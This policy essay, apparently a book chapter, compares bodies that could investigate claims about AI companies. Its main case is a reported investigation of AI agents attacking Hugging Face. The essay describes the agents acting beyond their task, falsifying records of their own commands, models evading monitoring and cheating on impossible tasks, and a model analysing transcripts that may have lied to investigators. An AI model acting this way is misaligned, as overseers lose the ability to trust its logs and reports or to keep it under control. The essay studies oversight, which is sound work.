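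## Which institutions could evaluate such claims about AI companies?

An evaluator checking whether a company's monitoring missed three evasions last month needs access to the company's logs, to the people who can explain them and often to the model itself. The evaluator's staff must understand the logs and must not depend on the company for money or a future job. They have to keep the logs secret, because a list of ways past the monitoring would help an attacker, and they have to finish before the next training run ends. Someone must also have a duty to act on the findings, because otherwise the company can disagree with them and carry on.

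No existing institution meets all these requirements. METR met several of them in the summer of 2026, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let three outsiders examine the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. They planned two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

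The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking test had contributed. That was reasonable, because the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agreement left out four things a regulator would want to know: whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether the attack was part of a pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI had investigated it.

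OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and on their last visit they received a much larger one, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then drew 100 of the agents' messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any evaluator who gets evidence from the company should run a similar check, because the company could otherwise determine the result by choosing which documents to supply.

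The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search the company's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents and run every model involved to see whether it repeats the behaviour.

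Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some of their own commands. The experiments were small, and the investigators found no agent that had managed to erase its past actions, though they couldn't rule it out. Logs are usually the best evidence of what a model did, so an evaluator also has to check whether the model altered them.

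The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. It made mistakes that nobody caught for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

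METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that, apart from the cuts they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A harder problem is that any evaluator who needs a company's invitation has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. The investigators wrote that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

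A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for this. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash, and thought the law should perhaps require both for serious incidents.

The report doesn't estimate the chance of human extinction. One of the investigators gave a personal view of the danger in a separate post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Keeping the two apart was sensible because a reader who finds the post alarmist can still rely on the report's account of what the agents did.

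### Evaluators who stay

METR arrived after the attack was over. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company all the time, might notice a missing fix before there is an incident or an employee has to report it. Embedding evaluators would also help with incidents that companies don't announce. According to Koch, OpenAI kept at least one quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

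Sam Altman said on 12 September that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". Later that month OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic has since given METR staff employee-like access, and OpenAI has described its pilot with METR and Redwood. This is progress, but the accord and both companies' arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end the access when an evaluator finds something embarrassing.

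Evaluators who spend months at a company may also grow fond of their colleagues there or hope for a job. American accounting rules address a similar problem by requiring the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to be replaced after five years. Evaluators could rotate more often, because AI develops quickly.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, employs researchers who test frontier models, often before release. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need the companies' money. But it tests models only with the companies' agreement, and it can't force them to hand over logs or stop a training run. If an engineer reported a concern and her company declined to cooperate, the institute could do little except pass her report on.

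Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In a June 2026 order, the White House asked companies for early access to their models, FedScoop reported. The House draft published two days later would have given CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

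CAISI is independent of the companies but not of the president, which matters if his officials are quarrelling with the company it is evaluating. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Even a technically sound CAISI finding against Anthropic might therefore look political, as might one in favour of a company the president liked.

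The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that both institutes lack. A scientific panel of independent experts advises it. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk, it can send the office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The office may then use its powers but doesn't have to. An alert could be a good way to raise a danger even when no company has broken a rule, because the panel only has to identify a risk. But a forecast about a model that nobody has built would probably be too vague to count as concrete.

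Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. It would draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. It could react quickly, but much of its information might come from the companies involved.

### Auditors whom the companies pay

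Several laws and bills rely on private auditors instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two kinds of review. A large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. For only the very largest developers, a licensed organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The annual audit would cover the engineer's claim about the missing fix, which concerns conduct, and the licensed organisation would assess her fear about later models, which concerns a hazard.

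The company would pay the annual auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. An official in the Commerce Department would license the organisations that assess hazards. These organisations would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct. Perhaps few organisations would accept the work without this immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it leaves the loss of their licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

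States have considered similar ideas. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a reason to accept a review, but also to look for a lenient reviewer. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state, set standards for their independence and given the public a way to report misconduct. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups with other state measures built around published safety frameworks, also provides for outside auditors.

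Licensing auditors can make them more independent, but they still can't run tests that nobody has invented. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework because the proposal's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that don't exist yet. This is a much bigger problem for assessing hazards than for assessing a company's conduct, because an auditor can already check whether a company ran the test its own framework requires, even if nobody knows whether passing it means the next model is safe.

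### Boards and courts

A company's board can see any document and delay a release the same day. OpenAI's safety committee has more expertise since Paul Christiano joined it. He has said the company is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. So a director can be frank about the danger. But the board is responsible for the company's success, and much of what it knows comes from the executives whose decisions it is supposed to judge.

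Courts are independent and can compel both sides to produce evidence, but they answer the legal question before them, which is seldom whether a technology could kill everyone. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). One complaint also alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, but a judge can decide whether OpenAI misled its customers without ruling on that threat.

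Some of the states want the courts to do something harder. Arkansas has asked for a halt to the testing of advanced models "until adequate safeguards are implemented", according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. A judge who granted that would need someone to say which safeguards were adequate. Florida's request for third-party oversight would leave the technical judgement to an expert. But Tom's Hardware doubts that a Florida order would have any force over development in other states, and OpenAI is based in California.

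| | Access to evidence | Technical skill | Independence | Who must act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | High | High, but it needs companies' cooperation | Nobody |
| CAISI | By agreement | Considerable | High from companies, low from the president | Nobody |
| EU AI Office and scientific panel | The office can demand it | Considerable, but few staff | High | Nobody, though the office can impose measures |
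| METR | By agreement | High | Takes no payment, but needs invitations | Nobody |
| Auditors under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Backed by law | Depends on licensing and on new methods | Moderate, since companies would pay the annual auditors | The company, where regulations require corrections |
| Company board | Full, but executives supply most of it | Varies | Low | The board itself |
| Courts | Can compel it | Low without expert witnesses | High | Whoever the judge orders to act |

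### Advice before disclosure

Before the engineer takes her report to any of these bodies, she may want to know whether an expert would find it worrying. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a service that finds independent experts to answer employees' anonymous questions. AIWI helps the employee phrase the question without confidential details, and the employee decides what to do after getting an answer. The engineer might ask whether competent developers ever continue training after a model has evaded monitoring, and which safeguards they would want first.

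This addresses part of the problem of employees each deciding alone, because she can get a second opinion without giving anyone else the means to publish her results. If the experts tell her that such evasions are common and usually harmless, she may drop the matter or go back to her manager with a better question. But they can judge only what she tells them. If her worry depends on a detail of the model's design that she has to leave out, their answer will be general and perhaps wrong. A mistaken reassurance could do more harm than no answer, so she should treat any reassurance as a reason to recheck her evidence rather than as a ruling.

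In 2024, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed an AI safety hotline that employees could call to discuss a concern with a knowledgeable volunteer. A conversation can bring out facts that a written question omits. But callers can also more easily say too much on the phone, and neither SB 53 nor Senator Grassley's bill lists private advisers among the people to whom an employee may disclose a danger. Advisers therefore need to stop callers who begin to describe secrets. A government hotline authorized to receive secrets would solve that problem, though callers might worry that asking for advice would start an investigation.

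### Two models from aviation

American aviation uses separate bodies to collect warnings and to investigate accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA's staff may call the person who filed a report for more details. They then remove names and other identifying facts, look for patterns and send out alerts. The FAA generally doesn't punish people for unintentional violations they report to NASA within ten days, but this doesn't apply to crimes or accidents.

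The FAA chose another agency to run its safety reporting system because pilots didn't want to report their mistakes to the agency that could revoke their licences. An AI version could likewise be separate from both the companies and the regulator. If employees at three developers each reported that AI agents had tampered with their own logs, analysts could warn other developers without saying where it had happened. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because perhaps six people know how a particular model evaded monitoring, while there are thousands of airline pilots.

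NASA doesn't determine whether each report is true, so a system like this would be a poor way to judge the engineer's claim about the missing fix. The NTSB is closer to what she needs. It is independent of the FAA, chooses its own experts and can subpoena records. The manufacturer and the airline may provide technical staff for an investigation, because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the findings and decides the probable cause. It usually publishes the first facts within about a month, but the full report often takes a year or more.

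METR also needed OpenAI's help to understand the company's systems, but it had to negotiate its questions in advance and let OpenAI redact the report. An NTSB for AI could choose its own questions. Like the NTSB, it might only be able to recommend changes, and the FAA sometimes declines the NTSB's recommendations. Having no power to order changes lets NTSB investigators criticise the regulator as freely as the airline. US law also largely keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes witnesses less afraid to talk.

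This model has a weakness for existential risk, since nobody could investigate an extinction afterwards. The body would have to study near misses instead, such as AI agents escaping from a test environment. The NTSB also investigates some near misses, and it can learn nearly as much from two planes almost colliding as from a collision.

### An invented warning, from intake to action

Suppose a country had set up an office with these powers. The engineer reports to it that three models evaded monitoring and that training continued without the fix the safety framework required. She adds that a later model could kill everyone.

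At intake, an official separates the three factual claims from the forecast and asks where the evidence is. The engineer gives dates and the location of the logs but sends no files. The official records the engineer's name where the investigators can't see it.

The next training run starts in ten days, so the official treats the case as urgent and orders the company to preserve its records. The order covers every model the company has trained that year so that it doesn't point to the engineer's team.

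Two investigators read the logs, rerun the monitoring on the stored transcripts and question members of several teams separately. When the company says its security staff had approved an exception to the framework, the investigators ask to see it.

**Finding.** They find that two of the three evasions were genuine and the third was a logging error. The exception exists, but it covers a different model. The engineer was right that the company had broken its own rule, though wrong about one detail. An expert who considers the idea of human extinction absurd could still sign this finding.

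**Action.** The company has to make the fix before the run starts, and the office sends the finding to whoever can impose a penalty.

The office still has to forecast the risk. It gives the same file to five experts, who don't confer, and asks each to estimate the chance that the next model will escape the company's control during training, even with the fix. They answer 0.1, 0.5, 2, 5 and 20 per cent. More work might narrow the range. For example, the experts could find that they disagree about how well the monitoring works on longer tasks, and ask for a test. But some disagreement will probably remain. It would be wider if the question were about extinction, because the experts would also have to predict what an escaped model would do and how governments would respond.

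Suppose the law allows the run only if the risk is below 1 per cent. Two experts estimate that the risk is below that limit, and three estimate that it is above. If the company has to show that the risk is low enough, it will probably fail, because most of the experts disagree with it. If the government has to prove that the risk is too high, it may well fail too, because two qualified people think it isn't. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the burden of proof decides whether the run goes ahead.

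No expert can derive the 1 per cent limit from the logs either. A society that accepted a 10 per cent chance of escape would allow the run on four of the five estimates, while one that accepted only a 0.01 per cent chance would forbid it on all five.

### How much risk is tolerable

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, or 800,000 expected deaths, would pass if its medical discoveries were expected to save a million lives, at least if the loss of all future generations gets no extra weight. William Saunders would not accept that model, because he wants the benefits to exceed the harms by a wide margin.

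Both sides of the comparison are also uncertain. Developers can make the benefits of a future model sound almost unlimited, and evaluators have no experience of a machine that cures most diseases or of one that kills everyone. A company could therefore pass by making optimistic claims about medicine, without making its model any safer. A fixed limit on the probability of losing control would at least prevent that, and companies would know the limit before they spent money on a training run. But it would also forbid some models whose benefits were worth the risk. Under either approach, people with no stake in the project should help to set the limit beforehand, as Adrian Kent argued for colliders.

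### Who has to prove what before work stops

According to Tom's Hardware, Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. That puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Politico made public on 16 October, would put it on the government.

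According to CNA, the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. No other federal body could suspend the model. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the department.

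The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same threshold but lets the government act first.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the work | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the secretary asks |
| What the government needs first | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Proof of imminent risk, and proof that nothing less restrictive would work |
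| When a court considers it | After the secretary makes the order final | Before any order |
| How the judge treats the secretary's view | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | Decides the case from scratch |
| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days at first, then up to 90 days at a time | 45 days, with the whole case to prove again at each renewal |

Critics thought the draft required too much of the government. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the bar "absurdly high". He objected that the draft required the judge to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, but not the harm of doing nothing. He thought it would protect the public less than existing law does. Charlie Bullock called the draft a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill", though weaker than the FRONTIER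 Act in important ways. He was surprised that it had no system for licensing auditors, since without one they would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome review.

Wiblin added that the draft made the commerce secretary a single point of failure, and suggested letting state attorneys general petition the court too. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring independent evaluations, ending rules like those in Illinois. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) pointed out on 5 November that none of the incidents AI companies had disclosed involved $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft's test is the risk of such harm, not harm already done, so the attack on Hugging Face could still help prove a case. But the government would have to argue from a small incident to a much larger one, and a cautious judge might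 reject that argument.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered these criticisms in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. He agreed that the bar couldn't be so high that the government never used the power when needed. He said that the damage threshold came from California law and that Anthropic would look at it again, along with ways to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The draft let a court halt a model that a company used only internally, which Mowshowitz welcomed as a big improvement.

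Some people thought Anthropic was asking for too much regulation. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that the draft's lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

Mowshowitz replied to Cimino that a court has time to weigh harms and benefits when the danger is an unsafe factory, but that losing control of a frontier model could be permanent. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. This is the better rule when a mistaken halt lasts 45 days and the harm from mistakenly leaving a model running is permanent. Suppose a halt costs a company $200 million and would certainly prevent the harm if the danger were real. The halt is worth its cost against a $1 billion cyberattack if the chance of attack is above 20 per cent, and against a $1 trillion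 harm if the chance is above 0.02 per cent. The government should therefore need less evidence as the possible harm grows, but neither bill's rules on emergency halts seem to provide for that.

If the standard of evidence fell without limit as the alleged harm grew, an official could stop any model by describing a terrible enough disaster. Anthropic has particular reason to fear this because an administration that disliked it has already suspended its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile secretary could stop a company's work for up to 45 days, and courts could intervene before the order became final only on constitutional grounds. Requiring at least one finding that an investigator can check, such as a failed containment test, would make abuse harder. Requiring a hearing before a judge within a week, with the model switched off until then, would also make it harder.

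Both bills also depend on the word "imminent". Anthropic's draft explains it as "present or impending", which is why Wiblin was unsure whether a risk of extinction next year would count, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same words. They could be read as requiring only the risk to be present, not the disaster. A company training a dangerous model today would then be creating a present risk, even if the model could do no harm until next year. A judge might instead want signs that the disaster was close. Congress could settle this with one sentence while Representative Trahan is reworking the act. Without that sentence, the engineer's fear about the third model from now probably wouldn't justify an emergency halt under either bill, though her evidence about the three evasions might help to justify one for the model in training.
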